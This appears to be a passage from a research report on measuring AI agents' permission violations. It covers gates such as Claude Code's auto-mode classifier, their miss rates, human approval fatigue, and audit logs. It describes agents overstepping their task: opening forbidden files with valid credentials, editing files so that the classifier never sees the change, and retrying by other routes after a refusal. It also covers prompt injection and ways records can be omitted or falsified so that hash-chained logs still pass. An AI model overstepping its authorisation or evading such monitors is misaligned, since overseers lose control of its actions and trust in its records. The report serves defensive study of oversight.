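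The averages also depend on which companies take part. Techzine reports that two-thirds of the participants in 2024 detected less than 50% of the attack steps. In 2025 the weaker participants stayed away, leaving only 11 companies, and the average rose to almost 100%. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has warned that nobody should trust vendors' claims of 100%, according to SecurityWeek. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says that many security staff struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE has not said which outcomes indicate better performance. MITRE is changing this for the 2026 round. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC 2026*, a programme of events from a MITRE research centre, promises "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results".

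### Prevented, logged and alerted

Attack-simulation companies run harmless imitations of attacks inside their customers' networks, where security products may be badly configured or only partly installed. The newest figures come from Picus Security, which sells these simulations, and describe its own customers. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Picus analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks from January to June 2026. Customers' defences prevented 69% of them, up from 62% in 2025. They logged 58% and raised alerts for 14%.

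These outcomes overlap, unlike the ministry's, which are successive stages. Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* (2024) defines the rates for all three as shares of all simulated attacks. Since 69% and 58% add up to 127%, at least 27% of the attacks must have been both prevented and logged. Some alerts may also have been for attacks that the defences had already blocked.

The published figures therefore don't give the share of *successful* attacks that raised an alert. About 31% of the attacks succeeded. If every alert concerned one of these, defences detected 14 out of every 31, or 45%. If every alert concerned a blocked attack, defences detected none of the successful ones. The 2024 report says that customers logged over half of the simulated attacks "after infiltrating environments", but defences also prevented 69% that year, so no more than 31% can have got in. The log score may include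 blocked attacks despite that wording, or Picus may have calculated it only from attacks that got through. If Picus calculated the alert score in the second way too, defences detected 14% of successful attacks in 2026.

The ministry would have a similar choice. If alerts come only from its monitor, its alert score is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%. If every refusal by a gate also raises an alert, the score is 94.5%, although the monitor is no better at finding completed violations.

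Prevention rates also varied widely between kinds of attack, which the average score does not show. Underhill reports that defences prevented only 37% of the simulated attacker's actions once it had a valid login. They stopped around 90% of attempts to spread to other machines by running services on them, but only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect data. An agent that goes beyond its task usually has a valid login already and often does little more than search and read. The 10% figure may therefore be the most relevant of these to the ministry's problem, although Picus simulated hostile intruders, not agents working for the owner.

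Picus attributes the low alert score partly to the rules that search the logs. Performance problems accounted for 49% of the rule failures it identified in 2026, up from 24% a year earlier, and log collection problems accounted for 41%. In terms of the ministry's three stages, customers record many attacks but miss them at a later stage. An alert alone does not count as a detection here, because someone still has to read it and recognise the violation.

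### Guarantees about an AI agent

Outcome classes can also describe what a system guarantees instead of what happened in a particular case. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) uses them this way for a group of AI agents that checked the identities of consumer credit applicants. To satisfy financial regulators, the lender needed to be able to reconstruct each of the agents' decisions from its case number.

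Controls can provide three levels of assurance against a type of threat. *Prevention* means the threat cannot succeed in any case that satisfies all the system's rules. *Detection* means the threat may succeed for a while, but a specified audit check is certain to find it. *Mitigation* means the controls reduce the threat without guaranteeing prevention or detection. The rules include letting an agent use only the tools assigned to its role, basing decisions on the current approved policy, and removing personal data before anything reaches the model.

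They rate five of their six threats as prevented. The sixth is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. They rate no threat as merely mitigated, although the rating for prompt injection comes close, because detection is guaranteed for only some injections.

In this system, software extracts a few fields from each applicant's documents and passes only those to the model, but a crafted value in one of them can still carry an injection. The audit check then compares the factors behind the agent's decision with the factors the lender's policy calls for, and flags the case if they differ. The check is certain to catch an injection that pushes the decision away from the policy, provided the record is complete and the policy is correct. It cannot catch one that leaves the decision consistent with the policy. For example, if the policy lets the agent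 either approve a borderline applicant or refer the case to a human, the check will not flag an approval that resulted from a hidden instruction.

The five "prevented" ratings also depend on every tool call passing through the gate and on the gate having correct information, such as each agent's role. If a script calls a tool directly, the log has no entry for the call, and the audit can certify a case that contains a violation. Guda and colleagues call this the dominant practical failure. If an administrator assigns the wrong role, the gate lets a forbidden call through and the audit approves it, because both use the same faulty list. An audit therefore adds less protection than it seems to when it shares a source of error with the gate.

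The system also doesn't count an agent's use of an authorised tool for an inappropriate purpose as a violation of its rule on tools. The ministry's agent did this when it opened the draft budget with a valid credential. Leaving out such actions can make the detection rate look higher. Suppose 40 of the ministry's 100 completed violations were of this kind, and its monitor caught 5 of those and 40 of the other 60. By excluding the first group, the ministry could report a detection rate of 67% instead of 45%.

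The most serious failure that Guda and colleagues report was caused by an outdated policy, not an attacker. The lender's compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the new policy document was still waiting for a reviewer's approval. The agent kept applying the old version and put applicants through checks they no longer needed. The system's operational monitoring missed the problem, which an internal audit later found. In safety engineering terms, this was an undetected failure, and the audit served as the proof test that revealed it.

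The paper does not report how many violations the system attempted, stopped or missed, and the lender's records are confidential. Its published code implements the rules but runs on synthetic data. The proofs therefore show what the design guarantees under stated conditions, but not how often a real deployment meets those conditions.

### Cases that are hard to class

A gate may stop an attempt without recording it. In the design by Guda and colleagues, the gate logs every refusal, but a sandbox without a network connection might leave only an error message in the agent's transcript. If the ministry's gates logged 450 of the 900 attempts they stopped, it would calculate a prevention rate of 450 out of 550, or 82%, even though the true rate is 90%. Logging all 900 would raise its count of attempted violations from 550 to 1,000, even if the agents behaved as before. Missing entries can also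 hide an agent that tries to open the draft budget fifty times a day. The agent has broken no permission if the gate always refuses, but somebody should find out why it keeps trying.

The three classes don't show whether anyone noticed a blocked attempt, because they separate detected from undetected only for violations that complete. IEC 61508's two-question scheme suggests recording separately, for every attempt, whether the action took effect and whether anyone recognised it.

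Retries cause a larger distortion. An agent that cannot upload a file may email it instead, and the agent in the Medicare incident moved on to the Medicare portal after failing to get data from another health body. Suppose each of the ministry's 100 completed violations came after nine blocked attempts to do the same thing by other routes. The gates stopped 900 of the 1,000 attempts, but the agents still achieved all 100 of their aims. If each attempt had a separate aim, the same totals would mean that the gates had stopped the agents from achieving 90% of their aims. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record that links related attempts.

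An action can take effect only in part, as when a gate pauses an agent's session after a script has deleted 40 of 100 branches. If the ministry counts the script as one action, it could class the violation as either completed or prevented. Counting each deletion separately gives 40 completed and 60 prevented, which describes the damage better but lets one large script count for more than many small incidents. The ministry has to use the same unit for attempts and outcomes.

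Violations that outsiders report count as detected, but not by the monitor. If the owners of outside servers told the ministry about 5 of the 55 violations its monitor missed, the ministry would have detected 50 out of 100 in total, while the monitor's recall would still be 45%. Because the two figures measure different things, a count of detections should include who made each one. The same violation can also belong to different classes for different organisations. For example, OpenAI's own review found the Medicare breach, which the Australian government's systems had failed to detect.

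Finally, some actions can't be classed from the record. The transcript may show a request to "clean up old branches" and a command that deleted them from the server, but no evidence of what the user meant. Guda and colleagues keep a separate status, "incomplete", for cases where evidence is missing but nobody has proved a violation, and they send those cases to a human. Suppose the ministry had 20 such actions in addition to its 100 known violations. Its detection rate would be 45% (45 of 100) if none of the 20 was a violation, and 37.5% (45 of 120) if all of them were. Without better evidence, it can honestly report only that range.

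## Checks made before an action runs

Before the harness runs a tool call, a gate can apply a fixed rule, ask a person to approve the call, or have a second model classify it. If the gate blocks the call, the model receives a refusal instead of a result. A violation can get past any of these checks if the call never reaches the check or the check wrongly allows it.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a tool call with a pattern. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow particular tools and commands, block them, or require the user's approval. According to *Choose a permission mode* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a blocking rule applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. It also lasts longer than an instruction in the conversation. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier in auto mode will block pushes, but it rereads that message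 at each check, so the block can be lost if the harness drops the message when condensing a long conversation.

Rules match the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, so the same command can delete only the build folder in one workspace but the source code and project history in another. A rule that checks only the command's text must treat both cases alike.

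Users also write rules that allow too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program, so they allow almost everything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because the commands they cover would otherwise skip the classifier.

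Another approach is to choose an agent's permissions when a task starts. For the spending summary, the finance ministry could withhold access to the draft budget. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests models that make this choice. RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. But Haiku also granted more unnecessary permissions, which a hijacked agent could misuse.

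### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode for people who were tired of approving commands one by one. It applies the user's rules first, then allows read-only actions and edits inside the working folder. It sends everything else, which normally includes shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

The documentation lists some exceptions for reads and edits. Edits to "protected paths", which hold the project's version history and the agent's own configuration, go to the classifier. The first time the agent uses a file-reading tool outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads. If the ministry kept its draft budget in a separate folder, Claude Code would ask the analyst once, and after a "yes" the agent could read any other file outside the working folder without asking.

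Anthropic tried giving the classifier the agent's prose and tool results as well as the user's messages and the tool calls, but this made it worse at catching overreach. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so when a delete command uses a variable for the folder name and the agent looked up that name earlier, the classifier can't check which folder will be deleted. Newer versions of Claude Code block such commands by default until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

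The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no to whether the call should be blocked, without any reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the call runs. If it answers yes, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage can overturn a block but cannot add one, so it can reduce false alarms but can also increase misses.

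When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how long the agent can look for a way around a refusal, but only if a user is there to answer. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end an unattended session at that point. According to later documentation, the agent instead keeps working, but the blocked action doesn't run.

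Agents that delegate work need further checks. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, and then checks each of that agent's actions. It also reviews the whole history when the second agent finishes, but this last check is a monitor, because by then the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

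### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

When Anthropic described auto mode on 25 March 2026, it published results from tests on three sets of actions. The first contained real tool calls from its employees' work. The second contained "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained artificial attempts to leak confidential data, many of them disguised.

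| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false positives by about 95% but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. To see why Anthropic might accept this, suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 9 of the 10, along with 849 harmless calls. Both stages together would block about 8 of the 10 and only 40 harmless calls. Whether avoiding about 800 needless refusals justifies letting through one more dangerous call depends on how much damage that call does.

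The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, though averaging several runs could produce it.

The interval also does not account for a possible bias in how Anthropic found the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

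In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

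### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many items it might cover, and how much damage a mistake could do. One prompt asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also contains other people's jobs and jobs with similar numbers.

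The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were violations and 111 were permitted. Auto mode blocked 27 of the violations and missed 115, or 81.0%. Ji and colleagues put the 95% interval for this miss rate at 73.8% to 87.4%, allowing for similarity among actions from the same prompt.

| Route taken | Violations blocked | Violations missed | Share of violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
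|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier (160 actions) | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Skipped the classifier (93 actions) | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 |
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The classifier misjudged 64 of the 115 missed violations (first row) and never received the other 51. These two problems need different remedies. A perfect classifier that checked the same actions would still have missed 51 of the 142 violations, or 36%. If the existing classifier had checked every action and misjudged the additional violations at the same rate, it would have missed about 70%.

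The 51 violations were all file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or removing a stored file, it often deleted the entry from the file that listed the jobs or stored items. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, since the agent was using whatever tool was available. Anthropic lets such edits skip the classifier because people can review and reverse them through version control. That works for source code, but less well when a file controls a live system and the change takes effect before anyone reviews it.

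The size of this gap depends on the benchmark, which kept the state of its simulated systems in files inside the project folder. Many real projects don't work that way. The classifier's errors of judgement are easier to isolate in the branch-deletion tasks, where the agent used only shell commands, so every action reached the classifier. It still missed 17 of 22 violations.

The classifier's decisions also appeared to depend more on how many items an action affected than on who owned them. It missed 94.4% of violations when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. In the higher-risk settings, the classifier missed fewer violations (74.7% compared with 88.1%) but blocked more permitted actions (34.8% compared with 9.2%).

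Auto mode made little difference to how the tasks ended. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 without it. In the tasks that involved restarting services, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32, even though auto mode correctly blocked only one violation. Safe completions fell by one across the other tasks. With one run per prompt, chance could account for much of the overall improvement.

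To label the actions, Ji and colleagues used fixed criteria, such as the ticket number and the owner, to determine which items the agent could change for each prompt. Another model, Claude Opus, then compared each action with that list. A human checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%, but a similar rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would mean about 30 disputed labels. According to Ji and colleagues, the disputes concerned edits with no clear target or edits to permitted items, so they may not affect the main result much.

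The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Anthropic used cases of overreach that someone had noticed in its employees' work, while Ji and colleagues wrote artificial tasks that placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. Both rates could be correct for the actions they cover, but the ministry can't infer from either how often its own gate would fail, because that depends on how vague its analysts' requests are and what sits next to the files they mean. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) moves towards more realistic tests by basing 69 vague maintenance tasks on documented incidents, including the deletion of a production database at the software company GitLab in 2017.

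### Human approval and approval fatigue

Human approval is useful when a request is vague, because the person who made the request knows what they meant. But people who receive dozens of prompts a day may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may mean that people review individual requests less carefully, although they can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

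A better test is to show people commands already known to be dangerous. For its August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

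The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89.0%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 the tester blocked a command that auto mode had approved. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The human check would have added less than one percentage point to auto mode's block rate, at least with reviewers as inattentive as these.

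This is strong evidence that routine clicking offers little protection, but weaker evidence about how good the classifier is. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the study, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a person's knowledge of what they intended matters most when a command looks ordinary. The testers had less to lose from a mistake because they were not working on their own projects, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

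Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and reported there that business customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. A later version of its documentation lists auto mode as the default starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on all plans. Anthropic had earlier recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

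Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the analysis left out harmful sessions that the safety systems had failed to flag.

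### Tests with deliberate attacks

An agent may also overstep because an attacker has manipulated it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it had withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are the better test because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit them.

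Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate evaluation of prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the effect of the checks. Willison wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation.

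### Judging the effects instead of the command

If a classifier receives only messages and tool calls, its information about `make clean` depends on where the Makefile came from. If the agent wrote the Makefile during the session, its contents appear in the earlier tool calls. If the file was already in the project, the classifier, like a fixed rule, has no information about what the command will delete.

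Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper to deal with this. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and withholds the output from the agent. A second model gets a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which outside addresses it tried to contact. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. Caper is still a gate even though the command has already run, because nothing has taken effect outside the sandbox when the model decides.

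They tested it on 682 coding tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm, and on 102 tasks of their own in which the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. They compared it with YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | SABER tasks completed safely | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm |
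|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in the official Claude Code program, but they replaced the classifier's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. The auto mode figures therefore don't describe Anthropic's product as sold. The comparison with Caper does isolate the method, since Caper used the same two models inside the same program. Both gates reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed safely.

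YoloFS helped when the harm was a deleted or overwritten file, which the agent could restore. On SABER, it left slightly more harm than no approval at all. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. Even on the hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid changes in only 66 of 102 runs.

Each of the 102 tasks also had a harmless twin, with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool. In the test program that Wu and colleagues designed it for, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. When the same model predicted the effects from the code instead of observing them, harm occurred in 3.9% of tasks, compared with 7.8%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the twins.

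These results come from Caper's own developers, who ran each task once and wrote the hidden-harm tasks. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and wrote code that behaves well only inside a sandbox. The sandbox also blocks network access. If the ministry's agent tried to upload the draft budget, the report would show the attempt before any data left the building. But a permitted upload would also fail, so the harness would have to run the script again with the network on. If the script depends on the time or its environment, it might then do something different from what the model approved.

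## What the record must contain

An auditor can recognise a violation that a gate let through only if the record contains the facts that the permission depends on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three results when someone checks an action against a rule: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. The result is undecidable if the rule depends on a fact that no relevant entry contains, however many other events the system logged.

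### One log entry, field by field

Suppose the finance ministry adopts a new rule. Before an agent emails a file to anyone outside the ministry, a person must approve sending that file to that recipient. At 10:02 an agent sends an email, and the system writes this entry:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom | Spending agent, session 8841, working for the analyst | Whose permissions apply |
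| Action and arguments | Send email; recipient: a university economist; attachment: file with hash 7d41 | Whether the agent sent what the analyst had approved |
| Authority in force | Outgoing files rule, version 3; the analyst's request | Which rule and which task scope to check against |
| Approval | By the analyst at 10:01, for file 7d41 and this economist | Whether a person agreed beforehand |
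| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Whether the action completed or was only an attempt |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different code, so an auditor can confirm that the agent attached the same file the analyst approved.

Without the arguments, the auditor would know that the analyst had approved sending the summary to the economist, but not whether the agent did so. The entry would look the same if the agent had sent the draft budget to a newspaper. Without the approval, the auditor would know what was sent and to whom, but not whether anyone had agreed to it. A blank approval field could mean that nobody approved the email or that the system failed to store the approval, so it is evidence of a violation only if the auditor has good reason to think that the list of approvals is complete.

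The account name in a log often doesn't show who acted. When the agent uses the analyst's credential, the ministry's file store logs her name. Delegation makes it even harder to identify who acted. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that gives a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, nobody can trace the request back to the first agent or its user.

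Proposed standards don't always require logs to include an action's arguments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, including the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log with only these fields would not be enough to determine whether an agent had broken the ministry's rule.

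The authority field needs a version number because rules change. The lender that Guda and colleagues studied kept applying an outdated policy, and an auditor with only the current policy could wrongly apply it to old cases. For agents, this field also needs the user's request, because the request sets the scope of the task.

The record must link each approval to the action it approves. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy requires a separate authorisation server to record an approval naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. For one email, the only approval is a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no approval for that email, so sending it violated the policy, although the user may well have wanted it sent.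 Neither the chat confirmation nor an approval on the server would show what the person understood when clicking.

The result field matters for reads as well as for emails. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the returned data. Nian and colleagues would count the action as covered but not recoverable. They also want the record to include refusals and retries. Suppose a policy check blocks an email and the agent rewrites it, gets a person's approval and sends the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule.

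### Five properties of an auditable system

Nian and colleagues group these needs into five properties.

| Property | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the required fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear |
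| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from user to tool |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

The measures are useful as a checklist, but nobody can calculate the first from the record alone, because it requires counting actions that may be missing from the record. Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough. Their scheme covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

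Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems fall short, and to support this they ran their own scanning tool on six well-known open-source agent projects. The tool reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. A project with careless input checks may also keep poor logs, but the scan looked for security flaws and not for missing log fields, so its results are indirect evidence about records. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system using all five properties.

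### How much structured records help

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company that offers an agent promises that it will follow certain rules and deposits money against the promise. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and gets paid if a fixed program finds one in the agent's record. The program cannot interpret a conversation, so it can check whether a recipient is on a permitted list, for example, only if both the recipient and the list are in labelled fields.

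Hua and colleagues tested the program on three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains attacks meant to make an agent leak data or send money. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers under written policies, and in ClawsBench they do office work. Hua and colleagues first used the records that each benchmark normally produces. They then changed the harness for τ³-bench and ClawsBench to log more structured information, such as the user's approval of the exact tool call.

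| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, original records | Detected, structured records | False alarms, original | False alarms, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not changed | 16 of 194 | Not changed |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

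Overall recall rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, with AgentDojo's original result counted in both totals. The whole increase came from τ³-bench, where recall rose from 18% to 60%. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks, and the τ³-bench figures better show how much the extra fields can matter when an agent works under a detailed policy.

The extra records may not account for all of the gain, because Hua and colleagues also revised three sentences of the τ³-bench policy to tell the agent about its new tools, and they labelled violations against the revised text. Recall here is the share of runs in which the program found at least one violation, which is easier than finding all of them.

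The extra fields did not help in 81 of the τ³-bench runs that the program missed. Those runs depended on whether something the agent told the customer came from the customer or from a tool. No simple field can record that, because someone has to interpret what the agent wrote. Most false alarms had a related cause. For example, in one AgentDojo task, a user gives his wife's email address and asks the agent to send her hotel details. The program flagged the email because the address appeared only in the user's message and not in the structured list of recipients.

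Three language models labelled the τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs by majority vote. Human reviewers checked 30 runs from each benchmark and agreed with 27 labels for τ³-bench and 24 for ClawsBench. They found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, only one of which the models had labelled as a violation, so the ClawsBench row is weak evidence in either direction.

### Integrity and completeness

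A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. It is complete if it contains every relevant event. Vendors of logging products often advertise integrity, but an auditor looking for violations needs both.

The usual way to protect integrity is a hash chain. The implementation in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works as follows. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and the system calculates the new entry's own hash from its contents together with that previous hash. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then

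hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

with a fixed starting value for h₀. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the start and reports the first one that does not match.

Suppose the ministry's log has three entries: the agent opened the published tables, opened the draft budget, and sent an email. Someone changes the second entry to "opened the published tables". The entry's recalculated hash no longer matches the stored h₂, so the check fails at that entry. If the person also replaces h₂, the check fails at the third entry, whose hash depends on the old h₂.

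A person who controls the whole log can alter it and recalculate every hash from the second entry onwards, and the log will then pass the check. Giving a recent hash to someone outside that person's control guards against this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, suggests copying the latest hash to external storage that allows additions but no changes. An altered log would produce a hash that doesn't match the stored one.

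Hua and colleagues tested this defence with a write to a file outside the agent's permitted folder. They deleted the write from the company's records before the system published a hash of those records. The check found no violation when the user had no earlier hash. When the user held a signed hash that covered the write, the remaining records could not reproduce that hash, and the user won the claim. The outside copy of the hash has to exist before the records are altered, so an organisation that publishes a hash once a day has up to a day to rewrite entries.

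A hash chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the harness doesn't log the draft budget, the entry for the email directly follows the entry for the published tables, and every hash still matches because the email's hash is calculated correctly from the entry before it. Consecutive numbering doesn't help either, because an event without an entry never receives a number.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own hash-chained record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

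Records also lose events even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects them and asks for one, but saves neither the rejected calls nor its own refusal. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Faulty storage can also cause losses. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on a governed execution architecture, measured a loss of 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to a log at once and 31.32% with eight. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly does not aim for completeness.

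### What a second record adds

Zhao and colleagues show with a short argument why the audited party's own records can never prove full compliance. They compare two possible histories of the same month. In the first, every email had a valid approval. The second also contains an unapproved email that the agent left out of its log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who sees only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and "every email complied" would be wrong in the second.

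Zhao and colleagues therefore define three verdicts for a claim about many actions. The claim is CONTRADICTED if reliable records establish one violation. It is SUPPORTED only if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor should name the missing record. For example, one bad email is enough to disprove the firm's claim about March, but to prove the claim the auditor must know that the records include every relevant email and that all of them complied.

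Before anyone reads the records, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records can support the claim only if an independent record rules out missing actions, approvals cover the exact arguments, and the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity. Meeting these conditions may not be enough, for example if an agent can bypass the system that writes the independent record. Zhao and colleagues proved the results under stated assumptions and illustrated them with invented records, but did not test the method on real or simulated audits.

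In the teaching example, the agent's signed log passes its integrity check and lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record shows that the fourth email exists, but not who sent it.

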